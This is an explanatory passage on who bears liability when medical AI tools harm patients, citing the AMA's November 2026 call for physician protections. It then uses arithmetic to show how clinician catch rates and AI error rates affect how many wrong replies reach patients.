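Health care providers are the liable party in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The association wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they require physicians to use a particular product.

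The association also gives an example of an error that no drill would measure. An AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician might be unable to check what information it used. Testers plant errors that a careful person could find, so even an accurate score overstates the share of all harmful errors that clinicians catch.

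Drills can still inform this debate, because they show how many harmful errors clinicians miss even when the errors are findable. The department with 50 doctors reviews 220,000 drafts a year. If the AI makes a findable error in one of every thousand drafts and the doctors catch 65% of these errors, 77 wrong replies reach patients each year. Training that raised the catch rate to 80% would reduce this to 44. Halving the AI's error rate instead would reduce it to about 39 with no extra work for the doctors, or to about 50 if the rarer errors made them less alert and their catch rate fell to 55%.
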